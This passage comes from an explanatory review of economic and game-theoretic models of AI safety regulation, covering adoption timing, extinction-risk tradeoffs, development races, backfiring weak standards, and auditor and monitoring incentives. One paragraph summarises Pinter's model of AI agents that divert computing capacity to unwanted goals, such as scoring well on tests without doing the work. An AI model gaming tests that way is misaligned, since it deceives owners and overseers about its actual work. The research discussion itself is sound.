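Full adoption takes about 40 years when the technology improves more slowly and almost 60 when it improves faster. Faster improvement delays adoption for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and most of the value of a fast-improving technology lies far in the future, so waiting sacrifices little of it. The result reverses if the damage in a sector is smaller than the output the new technology produces there.

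The 20 percent is a rough guess. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 percent, then doubled that figure to cover lesser misuse. They say there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values and that their conclusions should be treated with caution.

Firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they count only part of the damage. The ideal remedy is a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, but regulators may not know enough to set one. More crudely, a regulator could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough, and leave the others free. Such a standard would be strictest at the start and loosen as evidence of safety accumulated.

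All this assumes that knowledge arrives with time, however little people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. The model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption and, with probability μ, a damage d larger than b. The more people use AI in the first period, the more likely the planner is to discover the damage before the second.

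Suppose that b is 1, d is 4, and the planner gives the second period a weight of 0.9. Without learning, the planner adopts AI only if the chance of damage is below 25 percent. With learning by doing, and if the planner can withdraw AI later, the limit is

(1 + 0.9) × b / (d + 0.9 × b)

which is 39 percent. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.) At a 35 percent chance of damage, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and gain 0.585 in the second, since by then AI is either known to be safe or gone.

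If adoption is irreversible, the planner is more careful. At a 20 percent chance of damage, the planner would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but now starts at about 69 percent of full adoption. At 27 percent, a planner with nothing to learn would not adopt at all, and now tries AI at about 45 percent. At 35 percent, the planner stays out. Gans summarizes how learning changes first-period adoption:

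| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower if the planner is optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The two papers disagree mainly about where knowledge comes from, and AI probably involves both sources. Gans is thinking largely of job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity. These harms depend on how millions of people react, so laboratory tests are bad at finding them, and society can often correct them. Waiting to learn from use makes much less sense if the first clear sign of danger might be the catastrophe itself. That would justify strict testing before release for the worst risks and a lighter standard, with good monitoring, for the rest. According to Gan, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two kinds of learning and derives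 a firm's speed limit, which changes as evidence comes in.

### Trading growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. (He is not the Jones who wrote about enforcement.) In the simplest version of his model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone.

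The acceptable risk of extinction depends mostly on how much people value extra consumption once they are already rich. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and Charles Jones finds that a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the last, and well-being has a ceiling that no amount of growth can exceed. In his talk *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones put the acceptable risk at 2 percent or less for coefficients of 2 or 3.

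If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would be about 25 percent, even with the higher coefficients. People who face a 1 percent chance of dying each year and discount the future at 1 percent a year value a constant flow of well-being at 1/0.02, or 50 years' worth. If their death rate falls to 0.5 percent, that value rises to 1/0.015, or about 67 years' worth. They would accept up to a 25 percent chance of losing the 67 rather than keep the 50 for certain. Growth hardly matters here because they are risking years of life to gain more years of life.

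Jones doesn't claim to give an exact answer, since nobody can measure the parameters precisely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects that the model leaves out the main arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues risky options. The Effective Altruism Forum post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the options of pausing to work on safety and of growing without advanced AI. Both options weaken the case for accepting high risks.

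In a 2025 paper with the same title as the talk, Jones takes AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. This is a more realistic question for a regulator, who rarely has to choose between extinction risk and no AI at all. He uses the exponential from the formula above but assumes that spending cannot remove all of the risk. He sets the chance of extinction at the end of the next ten years at 1 percent, half of it removable, and values an average American's life at $10 million. He also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

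The numbers are large because the stakes are high. People who value their lives at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

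Other assumptions give very different answers. Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, but it was zero in 33 percent of them. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or hard to reduce. This would be the case, for example, if the starting risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and everything else stayed the same. As spending becomes more effective, the best share of GDP rises and then falls, as in the formula. It is 7.2 percent if a year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk, 15.8 percent if it removes half, and 12.5 percent if it removes 80 percent.

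Jones chose the effectiveness figures for illustration, and they are the weakest part of the calculation. He told Dave Gilson of Stanford's business school that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was (Gilson 2026). The estimate is better evidence that society spends too little on AI safety than it is for any particular standard, because it does not distinguish between paying for research, testing longer and releasing later.

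### Competition, prices and falling costs

In the models so far, a planner makes the choice. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race removes a firm's reason to be careful, even if a disaster would destroy the firm too. Two players compete to release an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human cognitive work. The system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first to release it wins a prize V. If it isn't, both suffer a catastrophic loss D. Because D is the same whoever releases first, it cancels out when a player compares releasing first with letting the rival do so.

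Suppose π is 90 percent, D is $10 trillion, releasing the system costs $100 billion, and the winner takes everything. A player in the race will release once the prize reaches about $110 billion. If it had no rival and counted its own ruin, it would wait until the prize was worth $1.22 trillion. A planner who counted both players' ruin would wait until it was worth $2.33 trillion. Tan calls the range in which players release at an expected loss to themselves the "suicide region". This range widens as D grows.

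Tan suggests two ways of closing the gap. One is to have the first player to release post collateral, which it forfeits if its system is uncertified. Closing the gap fully would take collateral of 2D, which Tan accepts is impossible for a global catastrophe. The other is to share the prize, and in this example the runner-up would need about 48 percent of it.

D cancels only if a player's rival will release an equally dangerous system even when the player waits. If waiting lets the rival wait too, or gives both time to make the system safer, D no longer cancels. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that restraint can last when the risk is high. Tan's model is best read as describing a race in which neither side believes the other can be slowed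 down.

Prices may also restrain AI agents. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to tasks the owners don't want, such as scoring well on a test without doing the work. When agents divert more capacity, firms need fewer workers, wages fall, and useful AI work becomes more profitable. Because profit is part of the agents' objective, this discourages further diversion.

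But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. That loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so agents have less reason to do useful work as it becomes more likely. The economy can then settle at either low or high diversion, and firms may invest too much in AI because each ignores its contribution to the shared risk. In a two-sector version of the model, they may invest too little in one sector. To get rough magnitudes, Pinter asked leading AI models for parameter values. Their central answers implied little diversion, but language models' guesses about misaligned AI aren't much evidence.

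Pinter's results also complicate the case for stricter checking. If every firm spends more on verifying its agents, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents regain some of their incentive to divert. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification in all firms at once can work better.

Restrictions on who can obtain a dangerous capability can weaken over time even if the rules stay the same. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) observes that reproducing a capability gets cheaper once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More and more people then find the capability worth acquiring, and keeping it from them may eventually take more effort than the authorities can sustain.

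If an export control multiplied the cost of acquiring a capability by four, and that cost halved every year, the control would delay acquisition by two years. Sytsma advises using the delay to build defenses against later steps on the path to harm, especially controls on whatever else an attacker needs besides the model. In the formula, k falls over time for access controls, and once it has fallen far enough, their best strictness is zero. A regulator who set the strictness of these controls only once, using today's k, would keep them too long.

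### Objections to counting costs and benefits

Some critics think cost-benefit analysis does not work for catastrophes. Suppose that a $1 billion harm has a probability of 10 percent, a $10 billion harm 1 percent, a $100 billion harm 0.1 percent, and so on. Each harm adds $100 million to the expected total, so the total depends on where the analyst stops counting. Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed. Tan cites the economist Martin Weitzman for the view that ordinary expected-benefit calculations fail in such cases and that strong precaution is justified.

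One reply is that real harm has a limit, though an enormous one. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent chance of killing all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States is an expected harm of $34 trillion. With c at $1 billion, the best s is 10.4, about four and a half times as much precaution as for a harm of $10 billion. This is reassuring only if each unit of precaution works as well as the last. If safety spending can't reduce half the risk, as in Jones's baseline, $17 trillion of expected harm remains however strict the testing is, and the only way to reduce it is to delay the technology or not build it, an option the formula doesn't include.

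A related concern is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a regulator can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict. Tan therefore argues for deliberately setting standards stricter than the estimated optimum, because delay only postpones the benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman model much the same idea without assuming infinite harm or an especially cautious planner. The argument is weaker where halting development is also dangerous. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which faster technological development can lower total risk, because society gets through a dangerous period sooner.

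The case for precaution doesn't depend on future generations, who count for little under standard discounting. At 3 percent a year, a loss a century from now counts for about 5 percent of its size. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, without any special concern for the far future, already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. They think this is a better basis for policy because giving the far future its full weight would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments could not impose. Jones's baseline also ignores future generations. Including one future generation the size of the present population raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

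Regulators use the $10 million value of a life for small risks to a few people, so it might not apply to the death of everyone. When Jones uses $5 million instead, optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP, which is still far above zero. The estimate also omits the loss of humanity's future, which probably makes it too low, and it is hard to see how a price for individual lives could capture that loss.

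Perhaps the most serious objection is that delay also causes deaths. If advanced AI would halve the death rate, then in every year that a strict standard holds it back, people will die whom it would have saved, and they can't benefit from it later. In the mortality example above, suppose that releasing AI now carries a 10 percent chance of extinction. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance to 9.7 percent or less, and waiting ten years if it lowers it to about 6.7 percent. So even when the medical benefit is large, a small reduction in risk can justify a short delay, but a long delay requires a much larger reduction. The calculation leaves out faster growth, which would strengthen the case against delay.

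Customers also lose when safety work takes computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between developing stronger models, safety research and serving customers, during an 18-month period in which AI speeds up its own development. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services over that period, about two months' worth, and the lab does the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. These figures again describe a scenario.

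Taking the computing power from capability research instead of from customers would delay all the benefits of the finished system, including the computing power it frees for customers. In the baseline, taking it from customers loses less value if they would get more than about 63.5 percent of the lab's computing power once development was finished. Below that share, the lab should slow its research as well.

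The effect of a safety rule depends on how it causes delay as well as how much it causes. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms racing to release a system that gets safer the longer they develop it. In this model, a minimum quality standard can make the firms release at the socially best time, but a stricter one lowers welfare by delaying them too long. A mandatory waiting period of any length makes things worse. If the firms would have released after 12 months and the rule requires a three-month wait, they submit their systems after nine months and still release after 12, with three months less development. This result follows from Qi's assumption that developers must stop improving a system once they submit it, so a review that allowed safety fixes during the wait might avoid the problem.

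## Game-theoretic models of AI developers and regulators

Several firms usually contribute to an AI product. For example, a company selling software that summarizes doctors' notes will probably adapt a frontier developer's general-purpose model. Either firm can make the software safer, but each would rather the other paid for it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suits this problem because a standard imposed on one firm changes the other's incentives.

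### How a weak standard can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI for one market. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the specialist, the developer or both. The developer then raises the product's safety from zero, and the specialist raises it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms split the revenue.

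In the simplest version, the cost and revenue parameters all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue evenly. If the developer adds x units of safety and the specialist adds y, their payoffs are

Developer: ½(x + y) − x²

Specialist: ½(x + y) − y²

The developer earns ½ from each additional unit of x, at a marginal cost of 2x, so without a rule it chooses x = 0.25. The specialist faces the same tradeoff and adds another 0.25, whatever the developer chose. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

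Now suppose a rule requires the specialist alone to bring the product's safety up to 0.49, with a penalty so severe that the specialist will either comply or drop the product. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, even though the firms were already exceeding the requirement, because the developer now knows that the specialist will make up any shortfall. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49 units. This leaves the specialist with a payoff of 0.0049, which is still better than dropping the product and earning nothing. The developer spends nothing and earns 0.245.

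A rule backfires when it leaves the product less safe than no rule would have. The drop here is tiny, but it is larger under some weaker standards:

| Standard for the specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
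| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.50 | 0.348 | 0 |
| Above 2 | No product | | | 0 | 0 |

Safety responds non-monotonically to the standard, meaning that it changes direction as the standard tightens. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue by adding no safety than it would save. Just above 0.375, safety drops by a quarter. It then rises with the standard until the product becomes unprofitable at a standard of 2.

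A "weak" standard is therefore one that requires no more safety than the firms would have reached anyway. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares such a standard to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers, who could then relax their own checks.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026. The headline of Yildirim's Gizmodo article, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (2026), is broader than the result, because in the model a weak standard that applies only to the developer never backfires.

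### How general the result is

One objection is that the firms could renegotiate their revenue split, and the first version of the paper lets them do so after the regulator announces the rule. If they choose the split that maximizes their joint payoff under the 0.49 standard, the developer's share rises to about 88 percent, the developer adds 0.245 to safety, and the specialist breaks even. The developer no longer shirks completely, but safety still ends up at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 combinations of standards and revenue splits, and found that standards can backfire under three theories of how the firms bargain.

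A wider range of standards backfires when the developer gets a larger share of the revenue. The range is 0.45 to 0.50 with a 20 percent share and about 0.30 to 0.50 with an 80 percent share. A developer with a larger share adds more safety without a rule, so it can cut back more when a rule is set.

The full model includes performance as well as safety, and spending on one can make the other cheaper or more expensive. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of effort and the firms would invest in both qualities without a rule, some weak standard on the specialist always backfires. If safety earned the firms nothing, they would provide none, and no rule could make matters worse. Customers pay little to prevent harm to outsiders, so the market may supply very little safety against catastrophic misuse. Backfiring is therefore a bigger worry for everyday product failures.

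The number of customers matters too. Suppose the same developer serves a medical specialist and a legal one on the same terms. Without a rule, the developer contributes 0.50 to safety because its work earns revenue from both customers, and both products reach 0.75. If only medical software must meet a standard of 0.74, the developer cuts its contribution to 0.25. The medical product then reaches 0.74, while the legal product falls to 0.50, a third less safe than without the rule.

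If there are ten specialists and a similar rule applies to one of them, the developer cuts its contribution by only a tenth. A frontier developer with thousands of business customers would therefore hardly respond to a weak rule for a single industry. It would have much more reason to respond to a rule that covers most of the uses that bring in its revenue.

### Standards as a commitment device

Without a rule, both firms earn less than they could. Each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, but the firm that pays for it receives only half, so each firm adds too little safety. If each added 0.50 instead of 0.25, total safety would be 1 and each would earn 0.25 instead of 0.1875.

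The developer and the specialist can't reach the cooperative outcome by promising to cooperate. If the developer goes first and adds 0.50, the specialist does best by adding its usual 0.25. The specialist then earns 0.3125 and the developer earns 0.125, less than the developer would have earned by holding back. The developer expects this and holds back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off than cooperation would.

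Laufer and colleagues show that a regulator can solve it by requiring the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1:

| Who must meet a standard | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Developer only (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Specialist only (1) | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Both (0.5 and 1) | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

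The rule acts as a commitment device, letting each firm rely on the other's effort. Much smaller standards also help. Requiring 0.3 from the developer and 0.6 from the specialist would give each 0.21.

However, putting some duty on both firms is not enough. If the specialist must reach 0.49 and the developer must reach 0.1, the developer does the minimum and safety still falls to 0.49. To prevent this, the developer's standard has to be about 0.24, almost the level the developer would choose without any rule. The EU's AI Act places duties on both the developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them, and in this model the effect of such duties depends on how demanding the developers' are.

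Laufer and colleagues suggest that the commitment effect might explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. In the second table, however, a developer earns 0.25 when a standard applies to both firms and 0.414 when the same final standard applies only to its customer. A developer's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that the rule it supports is mutually beneficial.

### Why Tsoy's model shows no backfiring

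In Tsoy's model of a provider and several competing businesses, a minimum standard never lowers total investment in safety. Tsoy attributes this partly to bargaining, but bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because a standard can still backfire in Laufer's model when the firms negotiate their revenue split. Two narrower assumptions seem to explain most of the result.

The two models differ in how the downstream firm responds when its supplier does less safety work. In Laufer's model, the firm adds 0.25 however safe the product already is, so without a rule, any cut by the supplier lowers final safety by the same amount. In Tsoy's model, safety work means collecting training examples, each of which costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the one before. The firm therefore keeps collecting until the product reaches a target level that doesn't depend on the supplier. If the target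 is 1, the firm adds 0.6 when the supplier provides 0.4, and 1 when the supplier provides nothing. A weak standard, such as 0.9, can't create free-riding in this market because customers would fill any gap the supplier left even without the standard.

The other assumption is about who pays for the extra work. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and then negotiates a fee with each business, and a business that expects to spend heavily on safety will negotiate a lower fee. In Laufer's model, the firms settle the revenue split before the developer invests. The developer shares the specialist's revenue but none of its costs, so it can shift safety work onto the specialist for free.

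Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the hazard. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency could plausibly fix this with its own examples, whatever its supplier had done. But Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model, and it is hard to top up to a fixed target without knowing what is missing. Tsoy's fees seem closer to how businesses pay for access to AI models than a fixed share of revenue, although a small customer paying a standard price has little chance to negotiate a discount for its own safety costs.

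In Tsoy's model, a safety requirement for the provider leaves the final product exactly as safe as before if the required level is below what its customers aim for. The provider does more safety work, and the customers do correspondingly less. The rule can still be worthwhile because the provider's work benefits every customer, whereas each customer's own work benefits only itself. Similarly, subsidies raise final safety only if they go to whichever side is paying for the last unit of it.

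Laufer's and Tsoy's models are most alike on strict standards, because in both, firms may give up if the standard is high enough. Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts the slower adoption as a loss, but it might be a gain under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, where waiting gives society time to learn about the danger.

### Imperfect penalties and imperfect tests

Both models assume near-perfect enforcement. Suppose instead that the specialist in Laufer's example faces an expected penalty of only 0.01 for violating the standard, however large the shortfall. It would add 0.25 without any rule, and adding more lowers its payoff by the square of the extra amount. It will therefore meet the standard only if the gap it must close is at most 0.35, which is 0.25 plus the square root of the penalty.

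Under a standard of 0.49, the developer has to add 0.14 to keep the specialist compliant, so it can shirk less, but safety still falls to 0.49. Under a standard of 0.80, the developer adds 0.45 and the specialist adds 0.35, so safety rises to 0.80. Above about 0.82, the developer is better off letting the specialist break the rule. Both firms then go back to adding 0.25, and safety drops to 0.50. With weak enforcement, a specialist-only standard can therefore fail by being too lenient or too strict, and the deterrence models also show the failure from strictness.

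Larger fines have diminishing returns here too. Quadrupling the expected penalty to 0.04 raises the strictest standard the firms will meet only from 0.82 to 1.02.

A regulator also has to measure safety, usually with a proxy such as a test. Suppose the specialist can raise its test score by training the product on questions like those in the test, at a quarter of what the same gain would cost through real safety work. This is a form of cosmetic compliance, which looks adequate to outsiders but does little to reduce risk. Customers still pay only for real safety, and penalties are again severe.

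| Required test score | Developer adds | Real safety | Score gained by training to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

If safety is measured accurately, only standards below 0.50 can backfire, but with this test any standard between about 0.48 and 0.70 does. A standard of 0.70, which is 40 percent above what the firms were already achieving, leaves the product no safer. Doubling the required score from 0.50 to 1 would raise real safety by only about a fifth. Improving the test may therefore increase safety more than raising the required score.

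A safety test can give wrong results even if no one manipulates it. Suppose 20 percent of the models that developers submit are dangerous, and a test fails 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. About 3 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. If developers may resubmit a failed model twice without changing it, and each result is independent, the figure rises to about 6 percent. Retries make the standard more lenient even if the pass mark stays the same, so a rule that specifies a test should also limit retries or require a fix before each one.

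### Races between developers

Developers also compete with each other. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn on a race to build artificial general intelligence. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the probability of harm rises. Like the players in Tan's model, the firms may keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative.

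This result seems to contradict Tsoy's because the two models describe different kinds of competition. Tsoy's businesses invest more in safety because they compete for customers, while the racing firms compete to be first. More competition among companies that build applications could therefore improve safety even if more competition among frontier developers reduces it.

The working paper predicts that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals will slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A binding standard is one way to make that commitment credible. This partly answers the worry that a country that regulates its own developers will lose the race, but only if rivals care about a shared catastrophe and believe that the standard is binding.

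Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that taxing or restricting resources isn't always the best policy. Governments could instead limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. According to the working paper, a public AI project that puts safety first could also help by encouraging private competitors to be more cautious.

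In some race models, called evolutionary models, developers copy whichever strategy has been doing best instead of calculating the best one. *To Regulate or Not*, by Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2020), uses such a model to study when a technology race needs regulation. In a simplified version, two developers compete for a prize worth 1 if they work carefully. A careless developer finishes sooner, which makes the prize worth 1.5, but it loses everything with probability p. Two careful developers expect 0.5 each, and two careless ones expect 0.75 × (1 − p) each. A careless developer always finishes before a careful one.

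When the risk p is above 33 percent, both developers are better off if both are careful. But a developer equally likely to face a careful or a careless rival does better by being careless when p is below 78 percent, so carelessness spreads. Between 33 and 78 percent, a rule that enforces care therefore makes the developers better off. Below 33 percent, it makes them worse off, because the speed is worth the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and conclude that a regulator should not impose the same rules on every race.

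The 33 percent threshold is based only on the developers' gains. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by an amount equal to the original prize, care would be better for society whenever p was above 20 percent. A large enough catastrophe could lower the threshold almost to zero. "Over-regulation" in these models therefore means more regulation than is best for the people whose payoffs are included.

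In a later paper, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), Han, Pereira and colleagues compare punishing careless developers with rewarding careful ones. Punishment can slow innovation where the risk is low. Rewards avoid this problem, but somebody has to pay for them.

### Auditors as players

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by Clark and Hadfield (2019), proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, which would compete to supervise AI companies. This could help governments that lack technical staff, but a private regulator that depends on developers for its income may have less incentive to look for violations.

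One way to give an auditor a reason to look for violations is to pay it a bounty for each one it catches. Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor 1, always detects a violation if there is one, and earns a bounty of 10 when it does. The expected bounty covers the cost of an audit only if at least 10 percent of developers are breaking the rules. If fewer are, the auditor stops looking and violations rise again, so they settle at around 10 percent instead of disappearing.

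In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use an evolutionary model to study how to pay auditors, and they warn against bounties. They recommend paying auditors by default and withholding payment when the government finds that an auditor missed a violation it should have caught. This requires someone to check the auditors, for example by re-examining a sample of their work.

Bova and colleagues also find that excessive incentives for auditors can reduce welfare. The bounty example suggests why, since each further increase in the bounty prevents fewer violations. Doubling the bounty from 10 to 20 cuts violations from 10 to 5 percent, while doubling it from 50 to 100 cuts them from 2 to 1 percent. At some point, the benefit of preventing more violations is less than the cost of the audits.

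### What these models can show without data

A model can refute a general claim by providing one counterexample. Many people would assume that a minimum standard below current practice is at worst pointless, but Laufer and colleagues show that it can backfire, even if firms are rational and the regulator enforces the rule perfectly. Tsoy's model shows that such a standard doesn't always backfire.

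Comparing the models also shows which facts are worth collecting. The disagreement between Laufer and Tsoy depends largely on whether application companies do more safety work when the underlying model is less safe, and whether developers earn less when they leave that work to their customers. Researchers could study both questions by examining contracts, prices and application companies' safety testing, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

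The models can't show how common backfiring is. Laufer and colleagues solved one version of the game for 105,651 pairs of standards and proved their theorem for a whole class of games. But the simulations and the theorem all assume that costs rise with the square of effort, and running more simulations can't test that assumption. The models also can't determine how strict a real standard should be, because a safety level of 0.49 corresponds to no known test result or amount of spending. Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law and cannot determine whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

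Outside the model, it is hard to tell whether a standard is weak. A standard is weak if it requires no more than firms would have done without it, and once a rule is in force nobody can observe what they would have done. A regulator could roughly estimate this by recording how much safety work developers do before the rule takes effect. If a rule applied only to developers' customers and the developers then spent less on general safeguards, that would be evidence of the free-riding in Laufer's model. Developers can also cut safety work for other reasons, such as pressure from a rival's release, so the regulator would need to compare them with developers whose customers the rule did not cover.

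## Why managers may stop supporting compliance

The models discussed so far treat a firm as a single decision maker. In practice, an engineer may skip a required test to meet a deadline, the compliance team may not find out, and the shareholders pay the fine. A regulator who fines the firm relies on it to control its own staff, and a higher fine doesn't always make the firm try harder to do so.

### How a higher fine can reduce monitoring

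*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) showed that monitoring employees affects a firm's expected fines in two ways. Employees who expect the firm to catch them commit fewer violations, which lowers the fines. But monitoring also uncovers violations that still happen, which raises the fines. If the second effect is larger, the firm is better off not monitoring.

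Suppose that monitoring costs a firm 5, cuts violations from 10 to 5, and raises the chance that the authorities detect each one from 10 to 40 percent. Each violation also costs the firm 3 apart from any fine, perhaps in repairs or lost customers. The authorities then detect one violation on average if the firm doesn't monitor and two if it does. With a fine of F for each detected violation, the firm's expected costs are

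Without monitoring: 30 + F

With monitoring: 5 + 15 + 2F = 20 + 2F

The firm monitors only if F is below 10.

| Fine per detected violation | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 5 or 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Raising the fine from 5 to 20 doubles the number of violations. The firm monitors at low fines only because violations also hurt it in other ways. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which violations do not otherwise hurt the firm. Monitoring cuts violations from five to three and raises the chance of detecting each one from one in five to one in two. The firm in that example does not monitor at any level of fine.

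More generally, monitoring raises a firm's fines if it increases the chance of detection by a larger factor than it reduces violations. In the first example, monitoring halves violations but quadruples detection. If it raised detection only to 15 percent, the authorities would catch fewer violations than before, and a higher fine would encourage monitoring. Higher fines therefore discourage monitoring most where the authorities would find little on their own. If they would detect only 1 percent of violations without the firm's records and 40 percent with them, monitoring would have to prevent more than 97.5 percent of violations to lower the firm's fines. AI developers may well be in this position, because their internal testing is hard for outsiders to observe.

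This can happen even if the firm doesn't confess. Arlen and Kraakman note that prosecutors can demand company records and that some laws pay employees to report wrongdoing. In its case against Princeton Newport, a securities firm, the government used the firm's trading records and recordings of its traders' phone calls.

Fines can discourage some kinds of compliance work but not others. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing, which makes punishment more likely, from prevention, which makes violations harder or less rewarding without increasing the firm's risk of punishment. Restricting who can copy a model's weights is mostly prevention, while keeping a log of every safety test is policing. A firm facing higher fines has good reason to tighten access and may have reason to stop keeping the log.

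Like a higher fine, a stricter standard can lead a firm to stop monitoring if it forbids things that don't hurt the firm. Suppose a new rule doubles the number of violations, to 20 without monitoring and 10 with it, and the added ones cost the firm nothing but fines. The firm's expected costs become 30 + 2F without monitoring and 20 + 4F with it, so it now monitors only if the fine is below 5, where the old limit was 10. A firm facing a fine of 8 would therefore stop monitoring under the new rule, and violations of the old rule would rise from 5 to 10. If each added violation also cost the firm 3, the limit would instead rise to 12.5, because the same monitoring would prevent more losses.

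### Rewarding firms that look

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to set a high penalty and reduce it for firms that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced fine should equal the harm from a violation divided by the probability of detecting it when the firm monitors well.

If each violation in the first example does 8 of harm to outsiders, the reduced fine is 8/0.4, or 20, and the full fine could be 8/0.1, or 80. The firm then expects to pay 30 + 80 = 110 without monitoring and 20 + 40 = 60 with it. These are also the total costs to society, so the firm has the right incentive. A full fine of just over 30 would be enough to make monitoring worthwhile.

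However, employees often can't see whether the firm is monitoring. If they believed a false promise to monitor, the firm would have fewer violations without paying to monitor. With a full fine of 80, it would expect to pay 15 + 40 = 55, less than the 60 it would pay if it kept the promise. Employees can work this out, so they have no reason to believe the promise unless the full fine is above 90.

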